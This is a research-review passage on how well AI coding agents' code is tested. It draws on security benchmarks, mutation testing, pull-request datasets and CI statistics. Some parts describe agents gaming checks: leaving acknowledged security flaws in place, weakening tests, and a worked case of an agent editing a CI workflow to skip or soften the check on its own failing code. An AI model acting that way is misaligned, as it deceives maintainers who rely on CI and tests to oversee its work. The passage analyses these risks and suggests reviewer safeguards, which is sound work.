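Functional tests check that software does what its users want, but they seldom check for the unintended behavior that attackers exploit. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 186 feature requests from real projects, each for a feature that human developers had once implemented with a vulnerability. They graded every patch with both functional and security tests. The best agent, using Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57% of the requests and secure code for 11.8%.

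Newer models have improved more at writing working code than at writing secure code. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. Agents fill in a function, write a whole file or rebuild part of a project from a description that never mentions security. Hidden security tests then attack the running program. The researchers confirmed that each attack succeeds on the original vulnerable code and fails on the repaired version. Six agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest share of tasks with code that was both working and secure, at 25.1%.

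An agent's own tests can miss security flaws. In one case, Kimi K3 had to write a service that imports uploaded archives containing YAML, a text format for structured data. It wrote 207 lines of code and 33 checks, and fixed a bug the checks found. The code then passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because its YAML reader let an uploaded file choose which kinds of program object to create. Two other agents used a restricted reader and passed every test.

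Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of functional and secure solutions from 24.7% to 46.2%, while its functional score barely changed. Almost half of its working solutions still failed the security tests. Agents also don't always fix the risks they identify. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found that in 90 of 434 runs that had produced vulnerable code, the agent had acknowledged the risk and left the flaw in.

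The researchers chose only tasks in which a vulnerability was likely, so these percentages do not apply to code in general. But on such tasks, a project that checks code only with functional tests would merge most of the vulnerable code, however thorough those tests were.

### Mutation testing

An obvious remedy for weak tests is to have the agent write better ones. The usual way to check whether the new tests are better at detecting faults is mutation testing, because coverage does not measure this. A tool or a model makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one deliberate fault, and runs the test suite on every copy. A mutant is killed if at least one test fails and survives if all tests pass.

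mutation score = mutants killed ÷ all mutants

Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of €50 or more, and its code checks whether `total >= 50`. A mutant has `total > 50` instead. Tests with orders of €20 and €80 run every line of this code but give the same results for both versions, so the mutant survives despite full coverage. A test with an order of exactly €50 kills it.

In Yu and colleagues' work on SWE-bench Verified, their model's initial tests exposed at least one wrong patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for lines that had not yet run raised this to 198, and adding tests aimed at surviving mutants raised it to 251.

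*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) uses mutants to test whether agents can write a strong suite from a description alone. The researchers wrote a detailed specification, typically more than 5,000 words long, for each of 165 open-source command-line applications. They also made an average of 74 mutants per application, each breaking one requirement. The agent sees the specification but neither the program nor the mutants. The reference suite kills every mutant, so a perfect score is possible.

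| Agent's model | Mutants killed by its tests | Its tests that pass on the correct program | Reference tests that its own program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

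The stronger models understood the specifications well enough to build programs that passed around nine tenths of the reference tests, and most of the tests they wrote were valid. But they tested too few cases. One specification called for a search command that accepts several files, and a mutant ignored every file after the first. Claude Opus 5 wrote a test with two files and caught the mutant, while GPT-5.6 Sol tested with only one file and missed it. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol a working copy of the program raised its mutation score only from 37.7% to 38.1%, so unclear requirements don't explain its low score.

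The 55.5% does not estimate the share of real defects that Claude Opus 5's tests would catch. Only one test in the reference suite kills a typical mutant, which makes these faults unusually easy to miss, and real faults may differ in kind. On the other hand, few projects have specifications this detailed. When Egashira and colleagues replaced the specifications with the developers' own documentation for 30 of the applications, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. A project with few tests may well have poor documentation too, which would leave an agent little to base new tests on.

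### Tests that run but check little

*VibeCheck* (Tabassum, Intesum and colleagues, 2026) examined what such tests contain. The study used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, to write tests for 15 student projects, both in three code editors with built-in agents and without an editor. Between 62% and 93% of the test files had weak assertions (assertions are the lines that compare a result with what it should be). At least 83% of the files from each tool left out important cases. Blocking errors, which stop a test from running, were less common, appearing in 36% to 76% of files.

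One of these tests was supposed to confirm that approving a missing item causes a "not found" error. It attempted the approval but checked the error code only if an error occurred. If the code wrongly raised no error, the test still passed.

The rates are less certain than the example because the same four agents graded one another's tests, no person checked the grades, and student projects are smaller than most commercial ones.

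Agents can also write tests that are too strict. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents write tests for 619 issues, then ran the tests on 82,579 patches that other agents had produced. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches on average but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Its tests reproduced the bug and judged every patch correctly on just 9.2% of the issues, the best result among 12 agent set-ups. This is a severe standard, since there were about 133 patches per issue and the researchers had left out the issues that were easy to reproduce. They also relied on the official tests to decide which patches were correct.

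One of GPT-5.6 Sol's tests for Caddy, a web server, required an error when a certain setting was empty. Neither the issue nor the official tests required that error, so the test failed a correct patch. A project that kept such a test would get a false alarm whenever someone replaced working code with other working code. Adding agent-written tests to a weak project can therefore give its developers more failures to ignore.

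### One misunderstanding in both code and tests

In the delivery example, suppose an agent reads "€50 or more" as "more than €50". It writes `total > 50`, then a test that expects a delivery charge on an order of exactly €50. The test passes and coverage is complete. Even mutation testing gives a good score, because the test checks the exact boundary, although it expects the wrong result there. If a developer later corrects the code, the test fails, which makes the correction look like a mistake.

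Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that a test of this kind can still extend coverage. Writing the tests first helped in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, but it doesn't help if the agent misread the request. The expected result then has to come from somewhere else, such as a person who knows what the shop promised its customers.

### Can an AI reviewer stand in for missing tests?

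A second model might supply that separate judgement. In November 2026, Shen and colleagues tested this on 90 agent-written Django patches that had all passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Of these, 55 were wrong and 35 correct, judged by Yu and colleagues' stronger tests and the researchers' own corrections. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. The models could read the issue and the code, run commands and write their own tests, but they had no access to the scoring tests, the official fix or the internet.

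| | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus: wrong patches accepted (of 55) | 37 | 26 | 25 |
| Opus: correct patches rejected (of 35) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sonnet: wrong patches accepted | 36 | 33 | 27 |
| Sonnet: correct patches rejected | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Haiku: wrong patches accepted | 43 | 35 | 28 |
| Haiku: correct patches rejected | 2 | 7 | 4 |

More effort helped all three models, although for Sonnet the difference between low and high narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for significance. Almost all of Opus's improvement came between low and medium effort. Its reviews at high effort cost about 12 cents each, while Haiku's cost less than one cent. But every model let through at least 45% of the wrong patches at every effort level. If one in six incoming patches is wrong, as among the Django patches that passed the tests, review by Opus at high effort raises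 the share of accepted patches that are correct from 83% to 91%.

The doubts about the stronger tests apply here too, because most of the wrong patches that the reviewers accepted had failed tests for behavior that the issue may not require. Of the 6 patches that broke a clear requirement, Opus accepted only 1 at medium or high effort, though 6 is too few to rely on. Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 described its defect. A developer could still catch those defects by reading the review comments, but not by checking only for approval.

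All of these patches had already passed one test suite, so the experiment doesn't show how a reviewer would do with no tests at all, but the figures can be used to estimate a rough range. This assumes that the original tests catch an estimated 64% of wrong patches and that Opus catches 55% of the rest, as it did here at high effort. If Opus also caught 55% of the patches that tests would have stopped, 45% of all wrong patches would get through with the reviewer and no tests. If it caught every one of those easier patches, 16% would get through, compared with 36% for the tests alone. An AI reviewer might therefore filter a single change better or worse than a moderately good test suite.

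Review by a model is a poorer substitute for tests over time, because a test for the payment timeout runs again on every later change, whereas a reviewer has to notice the problem afresh whenever somebody touches that code. Asking the same model twice may not help much either. When Opus reviewed 20 of the patches again at high effort, it gave the same verdict on all 20. Adding a different model helps, but less than it would if the two models' errors were independent. Of the 55 wrong patches, 21 (38%) got past both Opus at medium effort and Haiku at high effort, whereas independent reviewers with the same error rates would both have accepted 24%. Littlewood and colleagues' covariance term describes this overlap. Shen and colleagues conclude that this kind of review complements tests and does not replace them.

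### What benchmark tasks leave out

Recounts use patches that the agent has already finished. In a real project with a strong suite, the agent can usually run the tests and fix any failures before anyone reviews its code. A strong suite may therefore improve patches as well as filter them, but comparing two verdicts on the same patch measures only the filtering.

The recounts also compare weak and strong tests within the same well-known projects. They are good evidence that weaker checks let more defects through, but they cannot show that AI widens the gap between weak and strong projects. Showing that would require people to do the same tasks under the same conditions. The security benchmarks cannot provide this comparison because their builders chose features in which vulnerabilities had already occurred.

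Tests on well-known projects may also overstate how well the models perform. Given only the text of an issue, Opus 5.5 reproduced 67% of the changed lines in the official Django fixes, not counting lines that appeared in the issue, so it had probably seen many of those fixes in training. It would not have memorized a company's private code. Surprisingly, as a reviewer, it accepted wrong patches more often when it had memorized the whole fix.

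Benchmark builders also remove many of the problems that weak projects have. Egashira and colleagues removed flaky tests, and Dan and colleagues restored the original test files before grading, so an agent gained nothing by weakening them. A failed test always counts in these benchmarks, but in a real project a tired developer can rerun the tests or merge anyway.

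## Pull request records: how much of agents' code is tested

Unlike benchmark tasks, changes in real projects often have no test for the behaviour they alter. Researchers can count how often this happens in public pull requests. They can rebuild a project as it stood after an agent's change, run its test suite and record which of the new lines execute.

### The AIDev dataset

Much of this research uses a dataset that Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) describe in *AIDev*. It contains 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents opened in 116,211 GitHub repositories up to 1 August 2025. Only 33,596 of these pull requests have detailed records, such as review comments and line-by-line changes. They come from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like.

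*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) identifies pull requests by a mark that each agent usually leaves. Codex, Copilot and Cursor work on branches whose names start with the agent's name, such as `codex/`. Devin has its own GitHub account. Claude Code adds a line to the description that credits Claude as co-author. The search misses pull requests if a developer renames the branch or deletes that line, and it misses AI-generated code that developers commit under their own names. AIDev therefore covers only the agent work that carries these marks, which is a fraction of all AI-generated code.

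Most of the sample also comes from one agent. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), Codex opened 21,799 of the 33,596 pull requests with detailed records, and Claude Code opened 459, or 1.4%. Codex came out in May 2025, so two thirds of the sample dates from Codex's first eleven weeks. Milanese and colleagues, who also searched commits for signs of agents and continued until April 2026, found Claude Code in 29% of the agent pull requests in their Java sample.

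### How many new lines the tests run

Dipongkor and colleagues took agents' Java and Python pull requests from AIDev and dropped those that changed only comments or documentation. That left 4,882, of which 4,387 changed program code. Of these, 2,176 (49.6%) also changed tests. The other half relied only on the project's existing tests.

The share of agents' pull requests that touched a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July, according to *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026), which covered all AIDev pull requests from projects with over 100 stars. Codex's share rose from 31% to 58% between May and July alone, while Devin's stayed at about a third.

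Leaving out tests did not seem to make a pull request less likely to be merged. In Dipongkor and colleagues' sample, maintainers merged 77% of the pull requests that changed code without tests and 62% of those that changed both code and tests. The gap may come from the mix of agents and projects, because Haque and colleagues found that merge rates with and without tests differed by at most four percentage points for every agent except Devin. But neither study's figures are evidence that maintainers generally insisted on tests.

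To measure diff coverage, Dipongkor and colleagues used merged pull requests from repositories with at least ten agent pull requests. They could build and measure 10 of 14 such Java repositories and 34 of 55 Python ones. If a pull request included test changes, they ran the suite both as merged and with the agent's test changes removed, to see how much diff coverage the agent's tests added.

Suppose an agent's patch for the online shop has 40 new executable lines. The existing tests run 10 of them, so diff coverage without the agent's tests is 10 ÷ 40 = 25%. The agent's tests run 14 of them, but the existing tests already ran 6 of those. Together the tests run 18 lines, so diff coverage rises by 20 percentage points to 18 ÷ 40 = 45%.

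| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests measured | 213 | 1,664 |
| Changed lines that existing tests run | 61.5% | 27.0% |
| The same share in the median pull request | 71.1% | 0% |
| Pull requests with both code and test changes | 64 | 605 |
| Their average diff coverage without the agent's tests | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| Their average diff coverage with the agent's tests | 86.1% | 34.5% |
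| Pull requests in which the agent's tests raised coverage | 35.9% | 22.5% |

In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, the existing tests ran none of the changed lines. If the agent added no tests either, a passing CI run doesn't show that the new code works. In both languages, the existing tests tended to run either all of the changed lines or none of them.

The agents' own tests increased coverage in only a minority of pull requests, and the reasons differed by language. Of the pull requests without a gain, 42.2% in Java already had full coverage, compared with only 8% in Python. In 74.8% of the Python pull requests without a gain, the agent had written new tests, but those tests did not run any more of its new code. Dipongkor and colleagues say these tests exercised other code but do not settle why. Some of the tests may instead have failed to start in the rebuilt environment, which would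 look the same in the coverage data. The agents' tests added the most coverage for new features, 13.0 points in Python and 47.3 in Java, although the Java figure comes from only 17 pull requests.

Error handling was among the least tested code in both languages. Tests missed 81.0% of the new Python lines inside blocks that try an operation and catch its errors, compared with 63.1% of ordinary assignments. In Java the figures were 86.0% and 16.1%, but there were only 43 such error-handling lines. The timeout defect in the online shop is in this kind of code. A test reaches it only if somebody simulates the failure, and in production it may not run until the payment company fails to respond in time.

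These figures describe open-source projects whose test suites outsiders could run. A project with a broken build may well have poorer tests than those measured, but a suite can also be hard to run because it needs special hardware or a paid service. The measured Java repositories had a median of 29,000 lines of code, compared with 102,000 in the full sample, while the measured Python repositories were similar in size to the full sample. Companies' private code could have better or worse coverage.

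### Do people test their changes more than agents do?

Dipongkor and colleagues did not measure human-written changes, so their low figures might reflect the projects more than the agents. People who contribute to these projects rely on the same existing tests.

The largest comparison, by Milanese and colleagues, covers 114,134 pull requests merged between January 2025 and April 2026 in 391 Java repositories. Each repository had at least ten pull requests with signs of an agent and ten without. An earlier, smaller comparison, *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026), used AIDev and covered four languages. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) compared 1.25 million commits (saved sets of changes; a pull request may contain several) from 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories.

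| Measure | Source | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that change tests, all projects pooled | Milanese and colleagues, smaller study | 42.9% | 40.0% |
| Pull requests that change tests, all projects pooled | Milanese and colleagues, larger study | 60.1% | 59.4% |
| Pull requests that change tests, same project and size of change | Milanese and colleagues, larger study | 55.0% | 45.8% |
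| Commits that change tests | Hora and Robbes | 23% | 13% |
| New lines that tests run, in pull requests that change code and tests | Milanese and colleagues, larger study | 51.3% | 48.1% |
| Test-changing commits that add mocks | Hora and Robbes | 36% | 26% |
| New tests that create mocks | Milanese and colleagues, larger study | 0.80% | 0.94% |

All the "people" figures probably include some undetected agent work. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) warns that methods for spotting agents are inherently noisy. Milanese and colleagues point out that these errors may not simply shrink the differences, because whether an agent leaves a trace may depend on the project and the type of change.

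The pooled figures hide a difference of about nine percentage points in test inclusion, mainly because agents' pull requests are concentrated in repositories whose pull requests change tests less often. Even if an agent tests its work as well as its human colleagues do, a larger share of agents' code than of people's code goes into projects with weaker testing habits.

Hora and Robbes found a wide gap between agents and people, but they didn't compare the two within the same projects. Part of the gap probably arises because they measured commits rather than pull requests. A person who writes code in one commit and its test in the next has one commit without tests, even though the pull request contains both. Their comparison group also includes every commit without an agent's mark, whatever it changed, including all the commits from 949 repositories where they detected no agent commits.

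The difference also varies with how much a project tests. Milanese and colleagues divided their repositories into thirds by how often people's pull requests changed tests. In the middle third, where 33% to 69% of people's pull requests did so, agents changed tests more often than people by a median of 13.8 percentage points. The median gap was 5.6 points in the third that tested least and 2.7 in the third that tested most. If people in a weakly tested project include tests in 20% of their pull requests, an agent with the median lead for that third would include them in about 26%, still leaving most of its changes without new tests. Individual projects vary widely around these medians, and agents changed tests less often than people in 114 of the 391 repositories.

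In a typical repository, agents' pull requests are about 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to add a test than people's pull requests of the same size, but 5 to 8 points less likely to modify an existing test. Milanese and colleagues suggest that outdated tests could accumulate as a result, although they did not follow test suites over time to check.

Milanese and colleagues got usable test coverage results for 3,619 pull requests from 95 repositories. The tests ran about half of the new lines, whether or not an agent took part. Coverage was an estimated 3.2 points higher with agents, but the data are compatible with anything from about 3 points lower to about 9 points higher. In pull requests that changed only tests, agents' tests ran 44.5% of the lines in the classes (units of code) they touched, compared with 55.6% for people's tests. Only 11 repositories had such pull requests from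 both groups, so that result is fragile.

In *Testing with AI Agents*, Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026) also concluded that agents' tests improve coverage about as much as people's. They used a much broader measure, the change in a whole project's coverage after each commit that added tests. In the three TypeScript projects where they could run the tests, the average change in statement coverage was between 0 and +0.07 points for agents and between −0.09 and 0 for people. Even a patch with 40 untested lines would lower whole-project coverage by only 0.06 points in a project with 50,000 executable lines and 80% coverage. The results also rest on 59 agent commits, and the comparison excluded commits without new tests. For these reasons, the results don't conflict with Dipongkor and colleagues' finding that many new lines go untested.

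Different definitions explain much of the apparent contradiction between two other results. Dipongkor and colleagues found that agents' tests usually add no coverage, while Milanese and colleagues found that tests changed in an agent's pull request run 77.4% of the new lines that any test runs. Dipongkor and colleagues count only lines that no existing test runs, whereas Milanese and colleagues count a line even if an older test runs it too. In the example with 40 new lines, the agent's tests run 14 of the 18 covered lines, or 78%, but raise diff coverage by only 20 percentage points.

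Java pull requests that included tests averaged 86.1% coverage in one study and about 51% in the other. The definitions don't explain the gap, because both figures give the share of new lines that the whole test suite runs after the merge, although Milanese and colleagues' figure is a model's estimate for a typical repository. The choice of projects is a likelier reason. Dipongkor and colleagues' ten Java repositories came from a dataset that requires more than 100 stars, while the median repository in Milanese and colleagues' full sample had three. If the choice of projects does explain the gap, the project makes a much bigger difference to coverage than whether an agent took part.

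In a third comparison, which Milanese and colleagues cite, Python pull requests written only by AI had higher diff coverage than human ones. The comparison pooled projects, so the difference may partly reflect which projects people use agents in.

A **mock** is a stand-in for something the code depends on, like the imitation payment company that never answers. Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, but a test that uses them shows only that the code works with the imitation. If the real company reports a timeout in a different form, the code may fail even though the test passes.

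Hora and Robbes found mocks in more of the agents' test changes than in people's, but the gap shrank when they compared commits within the same repository. In repositories with 10 to 49 agent commits, the median shares were 27% for agents and 24% for people, a difference they call negligible. With 50 or more agent commits, the shares were 36% and 28%, which they call a small effect.

Milanese and colleagues detected no difference in mock use in Java. They compared individual tests of the same length and counted only mocks created inside the test itself, so they missed mocks that several tests share. Hora and Robbes counted a commit if it introduced at least one new name containing a word such as "mock", "stub" or "fake". A commit with more test code is more likely to meet that condition, and they did not adjust for size. Because the two studies used different methods and covered different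 languages, they cannot show whether agents prefer mocks or just write more test code at once. Hora and Robbes also did not judge whether any particular mock was excessive, despite the title of their paper.

### Why coverage is an upper limit on protection

Because coverage records only which lines ran, it sets no more than an upper limit on the faults that tests can catch. For faults that take effect when a new line runs,

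share caught = share on lines that tests run × share of those that the tests notice.

If faults are spread evenly over the new lines, the share that tests catch cannot exceed diff coverage. Average coverage in the Python pull requests was 34.5%, even with the agents' tests included, so perfect checks on every covered line would catch about a third of such faults. If the tests caught 70% of the faults on covered lines, they would catch 24% of the total. That is less than half of the 55% assumed for the low-capability team in Alenezi's simulation. The limit doesn't apply to every defect. For example, an existing test can expose a mistakenly deleted line without running any new code.

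Milanese and colleagues looked for tests that run code without checking anything. They found no explicit check in 6.4% of the tests added in agents' pull requests, compared with 10.6% of those added in people's. Some of these tests may do their checking through a shared helper function, which people use somewhat more often than agents do. A test that has a check may still have a poor one, and mutation testing would measure how good the checks are. Coverage doesn't show whether a test is flaky.

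Existing tests can lose their checks as well. Among the tests that pull requests modified, 0.79% lost their last explicit check when an agent was involved, compared with 0.49% when no agent was. These losses were concentrated in a few projects, and in seven repositories agents were clearly the more frequent cause. Milanese and colleagues did not examine whether the checks had moved to a helper, and they conclude that the data don't show whether agents weaken tests more often than people do.

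Low coverage does not prove that agents' changes contain more defects. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 merged human ones from popular repositories in AIDev. All were Python projects, and Python is the language in which Dipongkor and colleagues found such low coverage. The agents' pull requests were about as likely as the human ones, or less likely, to contain commits that introduced bugs, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. One reason may be that people mainly gave agents repetitive, well-structured tasks, which leave less room for error. Data collection also ended in November 2025, only months after most of the agents' changes, so the comparison leaves out bugs that nobody had noticed by then, and quiet failures in untested code are among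 the easiest to miss.

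## Pipeline records: what happens when agents' changes reach continuous integration

A failing test protects a project only if someone rejects the change because of it. GitHub records both check results and merge decisions, so researchers can see how often maintainers act on failures in agents' pull requests. Most of this research again uses AIDev, the dataset of agents' pull requests up to mid-2025.

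### Do failed checks keep agents' changes out?

In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) counted the checks that failed on the last commit of each of the 33,596 AIDev pull requests with detailed records. These checks include tests, style rules and anything else the project runs automatically. Maintainers merged 71.5% of the pull requests. Each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of merging in a statistical model that also included the size of the change and the amount of review.

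Odds are the number merged divided by the number not merged, so a merge rate of 71.5% means odds of about 2.5 to 1. From there, one more failed check would lower the merge rate to 68%, and five would lower it to 53%. If every check had to pass before merging, a single failure would have brought the rate close to zero, so many of the failed checks were probably optional, or someone with administrator rights overrode them. However, the model gives every additional failure the same weight, so it may understate the effect of the first failure and overstate the effect of later ones.

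The association also does not prove that failed checks caused the rejections. A developer who loses interest in a change has no reason to fix it, so failed checks can result from abandonment. The count also misses some cases where checks caught a problem, because a failure that the agent fixed before the merge no longer shows on the last commit.

Ehsani and colleagues also sampled 600 rejected pull requests and read the 562 that were still accessible to find the main reason for each rejection. No person had engaged meaningfully with 228, and 142 duplicated other work. Another 99 had failed the build or the tests. Reviewers had objected to wrong or incomplete code in only 34, so automated checks led to about three times as many rejections of faulty code as reviewers did.

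The balance was closer among bug fixes. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, examined 326 fixes that maintainers had closed without merging. The main reason was that another pull request had already solved the problem in 72 cases, that tests failed in 59, and that the fix was wrong or incomplete in 50. But Codex wrote 50 of the 59 fixes closed for failing tests, and the other four agents wrote the remaining nine. How often tests stop an agent's fix may therefore depend heavily on which agent wrote it, or on the projects where people use that agent.

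Gates do stop some of the agents' changes, but these studies can't show what share of the faulty changes the gates stop, because nobody checked how many of the merged changes were faulty.

### Failure rates by agent

*Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows* (Shah, Habib and colleagues, 2026) analysed 61,837 CI runs triggered by agents' pull requests in 2,355 repositories. About 19% of the runs failed. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) collected 99,930 runs for pull requests from the same dataset. The table shows these runs' success rates beside Ehsani and colleagues' merge rates. Ghaleb's column covers only pull requests that did not change the CI configuration.

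| Agent | Pull requests merged (Ehsani and colleagues) | Successful runs (Shah and colleagues) | Successful runs (Ghaleb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6% | 94.4% of 180 | 64.1% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 72.4% of 3,031 | 79.1% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 64.9% of 37 | 72.4% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 77.4% of 43,852 | 81.3% |
| Copilot | 43.0% | 93.3% of 14,179 | 68.8% |

The two agents with the highest success rates in Shah and colleagues' data have the lowest in Ghaleb's, partly because Ghaleb included cancelled runs, while Shah and colleagues kept only runs that had succeeded or failed. Shah and colleagues also kept only runs that they could attribute to the agent itself. Codex opened most of the pull requests but was left with only 180 runs, probably because GitHub records most of its runs under the name of the developer who requested the work. Neither ranking reliably shows which agent writes better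 code.

In Ghaleb's data, Codex has the lowest share of successful runs, yet maintainers merged its pull requests most often. Its changes may have failed at first but usually passed in the end, or maintainers may have merged many of them with failures unresolved. Run totals don't show which explanation is right.

Shah and colleagues also found that repositories with more agent pull requests tended to have lower success rates, with a rank correlation of −0.34 (−1 would mean exactly opposite orderings). They suggest that more agent activity may make CI less reliable, but small samples alone could produce such a correlation. If every run had an 80% chance of success, a repository with one run would score 100% four times out of five, while a repository with 20 runs would do so about once in a hundred times. Busy repositories would therefore tend to rank lower even if their code were no worse.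 The correlation could also arise if larger projects run stricter checks. Because neither study measured runs for human-written pull requests, the rates don't show whether agents fail more often than people do.

### When an agent changes the gate itself

Projects normally keep their CI configuration in files beside the code, so agents can edit it too. Ghaleb found 7,817 changes to CI configuration among agents' 711,923 file changes (about 1.1%), in 2,383 pull requests (roughly 7% of the total). Maintainers merged 67.8% of these pull requests, compared with 71.8% of the others. But the pattern differed between agents. Maintainers merged Copilot's and Devin's pull requests more often when they changed CI configuration, and Codex's less often.

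Runs succeeded about equally often for pull requests that changed the configuration of GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service (75.6%), and for those that didn't (74.9%). Ghaleb concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their regular code. The edited pipelines run, but a successful run is much weaker evidence of reliability when an agent changes the pipeline that checks the code than when it changes the code itself.

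When an agent edits the online shop's payment function, the existing tests check the new code. But if it edits the workflow that runs those tests, GitHub normally uses the edited workflow to check the pull request, so the agent can weaken the check on its own work. Suppose the timeout test fails and the agent adds a setting that lets the job continue after an error. The run now succeeds even though the unpaid order still goes through. The agent could get the same result by deleting the job or by adding a condition that skips it, since GitHub reports a skipped job as a success. If the change is merged, every later pull request gets the weaker check too.

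A reviewer therefore needs to check that the new workflow still fails when it should. The reviewer can run the old and new workflows on the same code and compare which tests each one executes. They can also put a known defect on a trial branch and confirm that the new workflow rejects it, which applies the idea of mutation testing to the workflow. A project can also require a designated person to approve any change to these files. Ghaleb did not sort the edits by whether they tightened or loosened the checks, so the results don't show how often agents weaken them. Many edits may have been harmless, such as adding a workflow or updating a version number.

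### CircleCI's figures from 2025 and 2026

AIDev stops in mid-2025, before most of the growth in agents' work. More recent figures come from CircleCI, which sells CI and publishes statistics on its customers' pipelines. The average success rate on the main branch was 82.15% in figures published in 2025, according to DEVOPSdigest's *Git Shipping Faster*. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) put it at 70.8%, the lowest in more than five years, and two updates followed.

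| Data from | Runs analysed | Success on main | Feature-branch activity | Main-branch activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–28 September 2025 | 28.7 million | 70.8% | +15% in a year | −7% in a year |
| 1–28 March 2026 | over 20 million | 76.7% | +7.7% in a year | no change |
| August 2026 | over 22 million | "recovered", no percentage | +40% since Q1 | +17% since Q1 |

A feature branch is where developers work on a change before merging it. In the first two rows, activity is the median team's number of runs per day. The last row counts the workflows active on a typical day, so its percentages cannot be compared with those above.

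CircleCI's follow-up to *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* labels the 76.7% a second-quarter result, although the runs date from March. The rise of almost six points is not strictly like for like, because the September data cover workflows that ran at least five times and the March data cover those that ran at least four times. CircleCI also changed how it identifies the main branch. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, a CircleCI newsletter (Confident Commit, 2026), describes main-branch success in August as having recovered from a five-year low. It gives no percentage, so it is unclear whether success has returned to its earlier level above 80%.

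Recovery time is how long a team takes to get from a failed run back to a passing one. In September 2025 the median was 72 minutes across all branches, up 13% in a year. On feature branches it rose from 64 minutes to nearly 80, while on the main branch it fell slightly to 59.2 minutes. The newsletter reports that developers were repairing broken main branches faster still by August 2026. A shorter recovery time doesn't always mean better quality, because a team can get a passing run by rerunning the pipeline or weakening a test as well as by properly fixing the problem. A long recovery time on a feature branch may only mean that the developer was busy with something else.

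The gap between CI activity on feature branches and on the main branch is also hard to interpret. In March 2026 the median team ran CI 3.9 times on feature branches for every run on the main branch. More feature-branch runs could mean that agents need more attempts per change, that developers abandon more changes, or that finished work is waiting for review. CircleCI's annual report attributes the gap to difficulty in reviewing and validating AI-generated changes, while the later newsletter suggests that teams may be starting more work than they finish. Changes would also queue before the main branch if the gates were holding back bad ones.

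### Does a lower success rate mean worse code?

In a February 2026 post, CircleCI concluded that AI-generated code "breaks more often". The success rate alone can't support this, because it depends on the checks as well as the code.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 changes to a project contain a defect and that its tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests catch 40% of the defective changes, 8 runs fail and 12 defective changes get through. The success rate is 92%, which meets CircleCI's recommended benchmark of 90%. If a better suite catches 90%, 2 defective changes get through, but 18 runs fail and the success rate of 82% misses the benchmark. With no tests, the success rate would be 100% and all 20 would get through. False alarms from flaky tests would lower the success rate without catching any more defects.

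CircleCI acknowledges that failures can be useful when they catch real problems before production, but argues that a fall this rapid suggests declining code quality. This is a reasonable suspicion because thousands of teams are unlikely to have made their tests much stricter in the same year. A failure on the main branch is also less reassuring than one on a feature branch because it usually comes after the merge. Earlier checks may have missed a defect, or two changes that passed separately may have broken something when combined. The failed run may still have kept the defect out of production.

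The recovery is similarly ambiguous, because success rates would rise if developers or agents had loosened the checks. However, the newsletter reports that teams were running more validation per workflow in August 2026 while their success rates improved, which counts against this explanation.

CircleCI's statistics also don't identify who or what wrote each change. Agents started 17% of GitHub's pull requests in March 2026 and over 40% in September, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). Over much of that period, CircleCI was reporting better results on the main branch, which casts doubt on any simple rule that more AI means more failed runs. But GitHub's users and CircleCI's customers are different populations, and better models or better checks could have offset the extra volume, so the comparison doesn't show that AI-generated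 code is as sound as human-written code.

Some failures have nothing to do with the change or the tests. *Quick thoughts on GitHub Actions Aug 26 incident* (Hochstein, 2026) describes an August 2026 outage of GitHub Actions in which some jobs stayed stuck in the queue and a bug showed failed runs as still queued. Growing daily load was one of seven contributing factors. Higher volume can therefore make checks less dependable even if projects don't change their tests, although none of the listed factors ties that load to agents.

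### Are strong teams gaining more from AI?

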